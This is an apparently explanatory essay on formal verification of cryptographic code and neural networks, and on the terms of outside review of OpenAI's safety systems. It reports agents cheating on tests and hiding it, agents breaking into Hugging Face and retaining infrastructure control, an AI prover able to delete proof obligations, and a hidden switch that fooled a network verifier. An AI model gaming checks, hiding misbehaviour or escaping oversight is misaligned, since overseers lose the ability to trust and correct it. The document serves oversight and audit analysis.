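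The findings weaken two other parts of the reply more. Bhargavan says that Cryspen always describes clearly what it verifies, but four months earlier he had written that its ML-KEM code was "formally verified for panic-freedom, functional correctness, and secret independence", without mentioning any unchecked modules. He also says that every proposed change to the repository must pass verification of all the code, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skips the slow modules. The flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which strongly sides with Kobeissi, says that only 58.4% of the deployed ML-KEM code has checked proofs and that none of the code specific to 64-bit ARM phones does.

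RustSec's *AVX2 Implementation Did Not Fully Reduce Intermediate Values* (2026) later reported a fault in running code. The fast ML-DSA code in libcrux for Intel-type processors left some intermediate numbers too large. RustSec knows of no input for which this fault crashes the public functions. The notice doesn't state whether the faulty lines had proofs, so it can't settle the argument either.

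### How Amazon handles the same problems

Amazon Web Services and Galois verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic code with a tool that runs the program on symbols instead of numbers, which produces a formula for the output. The tool then proves that this formula equals the one in the specification. This method suits cryptographic code because most of its loops run a fixed number of times. *Crux, a Precise Verifier for Rust and Other Languages* (2024) notes that the team verified production code in C and x86 assembly without modifying it. When the proof is about assembly, it doesn't depend on a compiler translating the code correctly.

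Kobeissi found the same types of failure in both projects, but in his view they differ in how they manage the boundary between verified and unverified code. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary, Amazon says explicitly that its proofs cover only portions of its libraries, checks them automatically after every change, and keeps machine-readable records of what is verified on which processors. Cryspen could adopt all of these practices without new mathematics. If the comparison is fair, the worst problems in libcrux came from poor record-keeping.

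### When the translation is wrong

*The Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, Symbolic Software, 2026), the follow-up paper, concerns hax itself. It presents five small programs that compile, pass functional tests and go through hax without a warning, although the proof misses something important about each. The paper reports that three of them also pass F*'s full checking. The other two fail it because of an unrelated limitation in the solver.

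One of the three depends on what happens when a number gets too large. During testing, a Rust program normally stops with an error. In the released version, the number usually wraps around silently. Hax models only the first behaviour. If unverified code passes −2,147,483,648 to the absolute-value function, the program stops in the model, but the released program returns the same negative number and continues.

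Another example uses a command that tells the verifier to assume a fact. Kobeissi's program sets a bit that it should clear and then assumes that the bit is clear. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so every check after that line passes. Signal's ratchet code contains two such assumptions, both about whether a step succeeded and how long its results are. They look harmless, but a reviewer has to check them by hand. They are easy to find with a text search.

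The third concerns rotation, an operation that shifts bits round in a circle. Hax's library declares this operation in F* but doesn't define what it does. The cipher ChaCha20 rotates by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places, but F* would also accept a version that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6. Ordinary testing would catch that error at once, because the cipher's output would differ from the published examples.

Kobeissi invented these programs to test hax, and he acknowledges that it does verify simpler code. It generates proper proof obligations for arithmetic and for loops with a fixed number of steps, and when he submitted code that violated its own post-condition, F* rejected it.

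### Where the bugs were in other verified software

Two earlier studies tested verified software written by others. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

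One of the compilers tested was CompCert, which has a proof that the machine code behaves like the source. Its wrong-code bugs were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. The researchers also found that CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so the compiler could emit an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler rejected it. They found no errors in the verified optimisation passes after about six years of processor time, whereas other compilers had many errors in theirs. This is strong evidence, because random programs exercise both the proved and unproved parts.

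*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. It found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects a protocol to the network and the disk. In Chapar, for example, the proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but real networks sometimes do, and a duplicate could make the data inconsistent. Three bugs were in specifications and two in the verification tools.

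| Software | Proved code | Specifications and proofs | Verification tools | Unproved code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2011 | None found | A missing limit in the processor description | None reported | Wrong code from the front end |
| Three distributed systems, 2017 | None found | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| HACL*, 2017–2026, according to Bhargavan | Wrong only where the specification was | 2 | None mentioned | Most of the bugs users found |
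| libcrux and hpke-rs, 2026, according to Kobeissi | None shown to give wrong results | 4 | Not part of the count | 9 |

The counts partly reflect where people looked. Kobeissi deliberately looked for where the verification stopped, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on assumptions. Even so, four groups found very little wrong with code whose proofs a machine had really checked. A reviewer with two weeks for a verified library should probably spend most of that time on the unproved code and the specification.

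### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a program, so formal-methods experts can prove things about it. A small network might compute a warning score y = max(0, 2a − b) from two sensor readings, a and b. If both readings lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2a − b lies between 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. This proves that the score is positive for every pair of readings in that range, even though there are too many pairs to test individually. Verifiers for larger networks compute such ranges layer by layer. The ranges tend to become too wide to prove anything, so the verifier has to split the problem into smaller cases.

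*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied a more exact method to 45 networks for an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units like the one above. One property it checked was that the network never rates "no conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The verifier proved many such properties, found counterexamples to some and ran out of time on others.

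For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which means that changing each pixel of a given picture x by at most a small amount ε doesn't change the label the network gives. In symbols, every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all pixels i gets the label of x. The proof covers only x and these slightly changed versions of it. It doesn't show that the label is right, or that the network labels a rotated picture correctly.

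Such proofs can also fail because computers round. In the usual 64-bit floating-point format, a computer can't store 2^53 + 1 and rounds it to 2^53. So (1 + 2^53) − 2^53 gives 0, while 1 + (2^53 − 2^53) gives 1. A verifier that reasons with exact numbers gets 1 in both cases. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used large numbers like these to hide a switch in a network. The verifier certified the network as robust, even though the switch made the network misbehave on inputs the researchers chose.

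Verifiers can be wrong even about networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) found pictures that such image classifiers misclassified when run, although a verifier had declared this impossible. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, add that the order of additions can vary with the hardware and even between runs, so a verifier that tracks its own rounding errors can still be wrong about the deployed network. As with libcrux, the proof holds for a model of the program, and the running program does something slightly different.

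The larger obstacle for language models is the specification. Robustness can be defined with a formula, but nobody has a formula for "behaves safely". Suppose a company wants to prove that its model never explains how to make a nerve agent. The proof needs an exact rule for deciding whether any given text is such an explanation. Chemists would disagree about partial instructions, and the same paragraph can be harmless in a textbook and dangerous in reply to a follow-up question. The company could train a second network to serve as the rule, but the proof would then show only that this network would never flag the model's output, and the network makes mistakes too.

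The software around a model is easier to specify than the model itself. For example, Paddock, a hypothetical sandbox, has a rule that it opens only files inside /work. The rule is exact, and a proof that Paddock enforces it would cover any file the model tried to open. The model could still write something harmful in /work.

### The argument over guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of the AI's environment, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be probabilistic. For example, an AI running a power grid might have to prove, before each change, that the chance of a blackout stays below some limit.

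The main argument for relying on formal proofs is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that people could let a powerful AI they don't trust write both the program and the proof, and rely only on a small, simple checker. If the AI submits an invalid proof, the checker rejects it. Testing offers no comparable protection against an AI that behaves well only while someone is watching.

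Formal verification is quickly becoming less expensive. It used to seem impractical because proofs took so much work to write. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that wrote the internal specifications and proofs for production cryptographic code in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99. People had to supply the contracts and a trusted library first, and the proofs cover only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions for particular processors. Because the AI could pass without writing the required proofs itself, CryptoProver's designers added checks for deleted proof obligations, edits to protected files, and proofs copied from the project's history.

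Critics mostly accept that AI will get good at proofs. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. Proving that a new molecule won't harm anyone would require an accurate model of the human body and sufficiently precise measurements of actual bodies. Nobody has either, and Dickson doubts that advanced AI would supply them soon. He also points out that a buyer can check a proof about a machine on her own computer, but would have to inspect the machine's hardware to know that the proof describes it.

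Supporters can answer that the world model doesn't have to be complete. Engineers already certify bridges with simplified models and generous safety margins, and a cautious model of a power grid may be good enough even if no model of human society ever is. This argument is plausible for narrow systems whose failures are easy to describe, but less persuasive for a general assistant that talks to millions of people about anything.

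The record of verified software gives some support to both sides. CompCert shows that a proof can eliminate a type of bug found in every comparable program. But in libcrux, an expert miscopied two exact formulas from a public standard, and the errors remained for about eighteen months. A specification of "no serious harm" would have no such standard to be checked against.

### Questions for a claim of "formally verified"

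A reviewer can test most such claims with a text editor and the project's build files. Kobeissi's paper recommends a procedure like this, and the other cases suggest a few more questions.

- Which files does the claim cover, in which version and for which processors? The portable code may have proofs while the fast version that most customers run has none.
- What exactly did someone prove? If a useless program, such as one that always returns zeros, would satisfy the contract, the contract says little about security.
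- Who compared the specification with the published standard? The reviewer can calculate a few values by hand. Decompressing zero with d = 4 would have exposed the error in libcrux.
- Does the build run every proof after every change, including the slow ones? A search for words such as "admit", "assume" and "lax" shows where the tool takes a claim on trust.
- Does the proof describe the program as released? The reviewer needs to know how the translation treats overflow, which compiler settings the project uses, and, for a neural network, how the hardware rounds.
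- Who tests the unproved code, and on which machines? This includes the code that calls the verified functions, where most of the known bugs have been.
- For an AI system, does the proved property concern the model's behaviour or only the software around it? If it concerns behaviour, the reviewer should ask to see the rule that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, and try it on some difficult cases.

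## On what terms do outsiders review a laboratory's internal safety systems?

Kobeissi could check Cryspen's claims without Cryspen's help because libcrux's code and proofs are public. But outsiders need OpenAI's permission to examine the software that monitors its agents. That software runs on the company's own computers, engineers keep changing it, and its records contain details of unreleased models. OpenAI can set conditions on what reviewers see and what they publish afterwards.

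A company that orders an ordinary audit also has some control over outside review, since it often decides whether anyone else reads the report. But an outsider who distrusts the audits of WhatsApp's service can still study the app on her own phone, whereas she can't study a laboratory's internal system unless the laboratory gives her access.

### Why testing from outside is not enough

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, the kind of connection software developers use. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model had tried to hide its misbehaviour.

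METR found this partly reassuring, because a company that notices and reports clumsy misbehaviour would probably notice worse behaviour too. But suppose OpenAI's monitors record 100 incidents with one model and 10 with its successor. The successor may misbehave less, or it may misbehave just as often and be caught a tenth as often. An evaluator who sees only the two totals can't tell which is true. METR concluded that the usual pre-release tests couldn't settle this, because doing so takes deep access to internal systems.

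The June evaluation also shows how much control a company can have over an outside report. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change any conclusions or soften its tone. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

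An informal understanding is probably enough for most reports. It is weakest when an evaluator finds something that could badly damage the company, which is also when the public most needs to read the report.

### Two researchers and a 61-page report

METR and Redwood Research had much more access in the summer of 2026, when they reviewed the monitoring system itself. The Straits Times gives the main terms. Each group sent one researcher, and the review ran from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documentation and some of its technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

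If both researchers were there every working day, they spent a little over six person-weeks on the review, about half of what Trail of Bits spent on WhatsApp's Private Processing. The researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring and in the restrictions on OpenAI's coding agents.

The reviewers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. Unlike the reviewed version of safetensors, that version isn't available to outsiders. They also can't find out how much of it was still in use when the two groups announced their results on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended.

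OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. Some of that difference is justified, because a detailed description of a weakness in a monitoring system could help attackers, and a future model could learn it from its training data. But a summary can leave out how each weakness works and still give the number of weaknesses, their severity and the status of repairs, as the tables in commercial audit reports do.

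OpenAI also had the right to redact sensitive information from what the groups published. Under some earlier agreements, the evaluators could disclose that a redaction had taken place, but this time they could not do so on their own. A reader who finds no mention of a risk in the summary therefore can't tell whether the reviewers looked for it and found nothing, never looked, or wrote a paragraph about it that OpenAI removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future reviews.

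The other weak point is that the reviewers did not verify the repairs. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. This may well be true, but fix reviews in commercial audits often find incomplete repairs, as the one for ExecuTorch did. OpenAI's statement also covers only the safeguards in production, so weaknesses may remain elsewhere.

### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

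After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the limits on their work in unusual detail.

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. They had planned for two, but the data they first received had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. They had agreed to answer seven questions, such as which models were involved, what instructions the agents had received, and what the agents did and in what order. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what the agreement left out: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how good OpenAI's own investigation was, and whether its planned repairs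 would work.

Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI after the attack would want to know whether the company had been careless and whether it had since become safer. The investigators could establish a great deal about what the agents did and why, but hardly anything about either of those questions.

The report also covers a narrow period, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last seven days. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May and still had some control over some of its infrastructure after 13 July, but both matters were out of scope.

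Even for those seven days, the investigators had far more material than they could read. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many from agents that had run for days. If all three investigators had read for six eight-hour days, they would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript. So they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, with human spot checks. Wijk and colleagues report that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

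An internal research model accounted for the other 95% or so. The investigators could not run it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had locked the model away after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not repeat a task under slightly different instructions to see what made the agents join the attack. They had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents had written at the time.

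According to The Decoder, METR later said that a full investigation would mean trying to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, checking whether the developer's planned remedies address the causes, and examining whether the agents would have gone further under other circumstances. METR thinks this could take weeks or months and that a shorter first inquiry is still useful because it gives the public the basic facts sooner.

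### Was it independent?

The investigators took no fee, but they used AI services worth roughly $400,000 at list prices, at OpenAI's expense. They wrote their own report, though OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond a general description of the scope and terms. The report marks the redactions, including one about how the internal model was trained and used. It opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, an assurance that readers of the monitoring review did not have.

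OpenAI commented on the draft beyond its redactions, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Authors often accept such comments, and a company may rightly point out a misleading sentence. Still, METR had told readers in June that OpenAI's review had not affected its tone, and in August it could no longer say so.

Critics object that a report can't be independent if the company under investigation chooses the questions and the dates, supplies the evidence and can black out parts of the text. They add that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for their next visit. If OpenAI disliked the result, it could decline to invite them again without having to suppress anything.

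By comparison, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, can subpoena evidence. It lets the aircraft's manufacturer help gather facts but not take part in the analysis, and the manufacturer can't exclude maintenance records from the investigation.

The objection is right about the scope but goes too far if it means that the findings are OpenAI's. The report describes hundreds of the company's agents cooperating in a break-in, which no communications department would have wanted to publish. The investigators also explained the terms they worked under so fully that critics could base much of their case on the report. It seems fair to say that the investigators were independent but the investigation was not, because they reached their own conclusions but only about the questions they were allowed to ask.

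The state of California may get answers to some of the other questions. ITPro reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which none of OpenAI's invited reviewers can do. But court cases move slowly, and much of the evidence may stay sealed.

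### The agreements of November 2026

The four embedded assessors that OpenAI announced on 16 November are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each will work on a different problem.

Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will send six people for four months. They will ask whether models work covertly against their developers, a question they divide into four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning about it could be detected.

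METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will assess how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire, which develops tools for inspecting models' internal workings, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs.

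The table gives the terms that the assessors or the press have reported, or OpenAI's general rule where that is the only one reported. A dash marks a right that these accounts don't mention, though the assessor may still have it.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | One training run; a broader review of monitoring is under negotiation | Six weeks from early December; a second visit of about eight weeks planned for 2027 | Continuing, with no end date reported |
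| Access | Code, data, training records and model versions relevant to the four claims; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | The internal workings of models in training |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions | One report, on released models only | Findings as the work goes on, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
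| Redaction | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Right to state limitations | Can explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | – | Can report refused requests and restrictions that affected its conclusions | – |

These terms are clearly better than those of the summer in one respect. METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions on their own, whereas Apollo and Transluce can both explain how redactions affected their work. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will also publish a list of its access requests with OpenAI's answer to each. If OpenAI refuses to show certain test results, readers will at least know that the results exist.

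Transluce can also take a dispute first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report. This gives some protection against an executive who wants to suppress a finding, but the committee belongs to the same organisation, and the agreement does not require it to tell the public what it reads.

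The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it can't publish any results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though its staff may examine at least one of them. These models are an important part of the risk because they may be more capable than anything on sale and people outside the company can't test them. One such model was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. If the August investigators had worked under the same rule, they could have published very little.

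### What an engineer says over lunch

Apollo's terms let it publish information from conversations only if OpenAI formally attests it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the rule quoted in thezvi, a newsletter by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. For example, if an engineer mentioned over lunch that her team once switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing down an experiment, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence, such as the monitor's logs, to publish this. If OpenAI declines to attest the statement, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

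Such a rule is defensible, because the engineer may have misremembered or described another team's monitor, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every remark. But it works well only if Apollo can get the logs. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. It has promised not to withhold information because it is unfavourable. That promise is valuable but hard to check, since a log that embarrasses the company will usually contain confidential details as well.

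If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, Boise State Public Radio reports. An engineer who wants to report a problem quietly would have to let her employer know first, so the conversation might not happen at all. OpenAI has a process for assessors to request an official statement on something they have learned informally, but it doesn't solve this problem for the engineer.

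### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as its employees. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same, describing it as "employee-like access". OpenAI seemed by mid-November to be the first of the two to let assessors in, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Critics were therefore comparing terms OpenAI had signed with a promise Anthropic had not yet carried out.

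The terms fall short of what Altman promised, and Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

Although the assessors get source code and unreleased models, they can miss things that employees learn from office chat and meetings without asking, such as that a test keeps failing or a deadline has moved. An assessor with Transluce's terms has to request additional material and wait for OpenAI to decide, and she can't request a document she doesn't know exists.

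John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gives an example of why the wider records matter. If a model does well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down, its developer may have made it safer in general or may have trained it on that very test. The model's answers could look the same either way, so an assessor needs the training data to tell the difference. Apollo's agreement should cover this kind of question where it bears on subversion, but assessors may not be able to get the data for other questions.

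In what may be the most important criticism, Mowshowitz says that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors will study models, tests and monitors, but none of their main questions covers whether managers skipped a required test before a launch or overruled the person responsible for safety. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than that proposal.

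Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also accuse the company of retreating. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to drop quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that no colleague could explain why they had to after such a promise. The three may judge OpenAI harshly because it dismissed them, but the assessors' own descriptions of the terms support their main point.

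The dismissals may also affect the assessments directly. OpenAI reportedly said it dismissed the three because they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. Whether or not that was justified, employees who have heard about it will probably be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

OpenAI says that nobody has yet agreed on how embedded assessments should work and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, considers the METR assignment very narrow but calls the four collaborations reasonable if they are a first step. The agreements give some support to the idea that they are, since Transluce and OpenAI already intend to do a second assessment with broader access, and the right to describe redactions has improved since the summer.

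### How far the fear of leaks explains the limits

AI companies have reason to worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets, such as how a large training run was set up, to rivals. A few organisations do most of the evaluations and hope to visit several laboratories, and their staff may later take jobs at any of them. METR accepts that developers may reasonably review reports for accidental disclosure.

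Some of the restrictions help protect trade secrets. Keeping devices in the building makes it hard to copy files, OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff lets it screen for conflicts of interest, and redaction can remove a secret from a report. The list of approved employees is harder to explain this way, and does more to prevent the company from being surprised. A reviewer who can read source code and training data has already seen secrets worth far more to a competitor than most of what an engineer would tell her.

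The ban on publishing anything about internal models is also broader than it needs to be to prevent leaks. A sentence such as "one internal model disabled its monitoring in two of 500 trials" would reveal little about how OpenAI built the model. The company could review such sentences one by one, as it does with other findings. A complete ban saves OpenAI that work and also prevents reviewers from publishing embarrassing findings about unreleased models.

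Reviewers' independence also depends on how they are funded. METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for this work, though the company pays for computing and, in Transluce's case, provides devices and workspace. They don't depend on a client's fee, but they have to find other funding, which limits how many people they can send. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help may benefit OpenAI greatly, but the public should expect less from Goodfire as an outside check.

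### AEF-1

Because these terms vary so much, readers need a quick way to see the conditions behind a report. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that evaluate AI from outside, has published a standard for this called AEF-1. It sets minimum operating conditions for an outside evaluation, covering the evaluator's access, independence from the developer and freedom to be open about the work. Transluce will use the standard in its final report to document the conditions of its assessment.

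For the monitoring review, the access section of such a record could list two researchers for three weeks, the internal code and documents they could read, the staff they could interview, and the date of the system they assessed. The independence section would state who paid and who chose the questions. The openness section would give the length of the internal report and state that the company had the right to redact and that the reviewers could not disclose redactions on their own. A journalist could then compare this review with Transluce's in a few minutes, instead of piecing the terms together from several articles.

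A company that sees such records from its competitors may also find it harder to defend a restriction that nobody else imposes. But nothing compels a company to meet a standard like this. If an evaluator insists on the minimum and rejects an offer that falls short, the public gets no report. METR and Redwood accepted terms they hoped to improve on, and a limited review was probably better than none.

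OpenAI said in its defence that there are no standards for embedded evaluations. That is fair if it means evaluations by people who work inside the company for months, which is new. But AEF-1 has already been published and covers the broader question of what an outside evaluator needs, and at least one of OpenAI's four assessors is using it.

### What the White House Accord asks for

OpenAI wrote in its November announcement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. It did not tie the announcement to Altman's pledge. The accord's standard is much easier to meet than the pledge, because an assessment can be independent without giving anyone the access of an employee.

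Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies are to set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the Accord. He called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

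The Accord mainly adds to OpenAI's own agreements a public statement by six companies that an outsider should check their controls. A company that breaks its word risks embarrassment and perhaps the displeasure of the White House. But no court could order the company to give an auditor more access if she complained that she had seen too little.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives companies one way to comply. The code's chapter on safety and security is for developers whose models could pose "systemic" risks. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which includes the leading models of all the large laboratories. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company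 that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The chapter provides for two kinds of outside review. The first concerns security, above all the protection of a model's weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to run a copy. Developers must specify which attackers their defences should withstand, and check that they do. The methods listed for this include independent outside security reviews, simulated attacks and bug bounties. The code calls for outside reviews where they are needed, which leaves developers considerable discretion.

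The second concerns the model, which qualified independent evaluators must test for systemic risks in addition to the developer's own tests. This is not required if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The code has no list of approved evaluators, so the developer picks them.

The developer sends the results to the European Commission's AI Office in a report on the model. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and the developer can leave out commercial secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken its defences. The AI Office may therefore learn much more than METR's readers do. But unless it opens its own inquiry, it has to rely largely on what the developer and its chosen evaluators put in the report.

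Monitoring systems like the one METR and Redwood reviewed only partly fit this scheme. The code treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat, so a security review could reasonably include the software that would detect the attempt. A reviewer who defines security more narrowly might check the protections on the model weights but not that software.

### American laws and bills

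As drafted in 2025, California's AB 1405 would require the state to keep a public register of AI auditors, who would have to enrol before doing certain audits. The bill included rules against conflicts of interest and a channel for reporting misconduct, but it did not require any company to order an audit. The public could learn from the register who claims to be an auditor and whether anyone has complained, but not how much an auditor had been able to see on a particular visit.

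The early 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers who met them. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its model. The private bodies would have reported every year to the legislature and the attorney general.

The legal protection gives developers a strong reason to let examiners in, because they would lose it if they refused. But if several bodies compete for the same few developers, the most lenient one may attract the most business. The attorney general could withdraw its licence, but only after noticing the problem. And if a body certified a developer by mistake, people harmed by the developer's model might find it harder to win compensation than if there had been no examination.

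Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits every year from 2028. Annual audits suit these systems because they change quickly. OpenAI was rebuilding its monitoring even during METR and Redwood's visit, and by November 2026 the version they had reviewed was four months old. An annual auditor could also check the previous year's fixes, which METR and Redwood did not do.

A legal duty to produce an audit also gives auditors some leverage, because the developer needs one who is willing to sign. OpenAI's assessors, by contrast, have to accept its conditions or stay out. Auditors have less leverage if the developer can choose among many firms and one of them will sign on easier terms. Much will depend on details such as whether an auditor may interview any employee and whether she can tell the public what the company refused to show her.

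## How is a disclosure policy for software flaws built?

OpenAI's embedded assessors agree on terms before they see anything, but an outsider who finds a flaw in published software has no such agreement. She may not know whom to tell, how long to keep quiet or whether the maker will sue her. Makers answer these questions in advance by publishing a disclosure policy. Companies that look for flaws in other people's software also publish policies, so that makers know what to expect from them.

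Most clauses in a disclosure policy come from two international standards and a guide. ISO/IEC 29147 covers a software maker's dealings with outsiders, from receiving a report to publishing an advisory. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the company's internal work, such as confirming and repairing the flaw. The CERT guide, from the centre that runs CERT/CC, adds advice for finders and for coordinators, who step in when a maker doesn't answer or a flaw affects many makers.

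Suppose a small company sells Winnow, a scanner that checks model files for hidden code before anyone loads them. The company promises in its documentation that Winnow will show an error message whenever it can't read a whole file. A researcher called Mara discovers that if Winnow runs out of memory, it stops reading and reports "no problems found".

### Scope, and what a scanner misses

The scope clause lists the products and the kinds of flaw that the maker treats as security problems. Without it, the maker's staff waste time on reports about abandoned products or intended behavior. For example, Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, has a command-line program that runs whatever code its user configures. Promptfoo's *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that the code runs with the user's own permissions and without a sandbox. A user whose own test script deletes her files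 has therefore not found a vulnerability. Complaints about a model's answers usually belong in a separate channel.

A scope clause is useful only if finders read it, and many finders now use AI tools. The blog post *Not a security issue* (2026) draws on about 500 code repositories that include a threat model. The threat model files have so many different names and locations that a tool has to search for them. A standard format for listing what is in and out of scope has existed for a couple of years, but the post's author had not seen a scanner that uses it.

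For a safety tool, the hardest question about scope is whether a failure to detect something counts as a vulnerability. ModelAudit, a real scanner of Winnow's kind that Promptfoo also makes, faces the same question. Some flaws in scanners are easy to classify. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws found by its Claude models includes three high-severity ones in the virus scanner ClamAV. In one, a miscount makes the scanner write past the end of a block of its memory. A file that triggers this error attacks the scanner itself, so the error would be a vulnerability in any program that opened the file.

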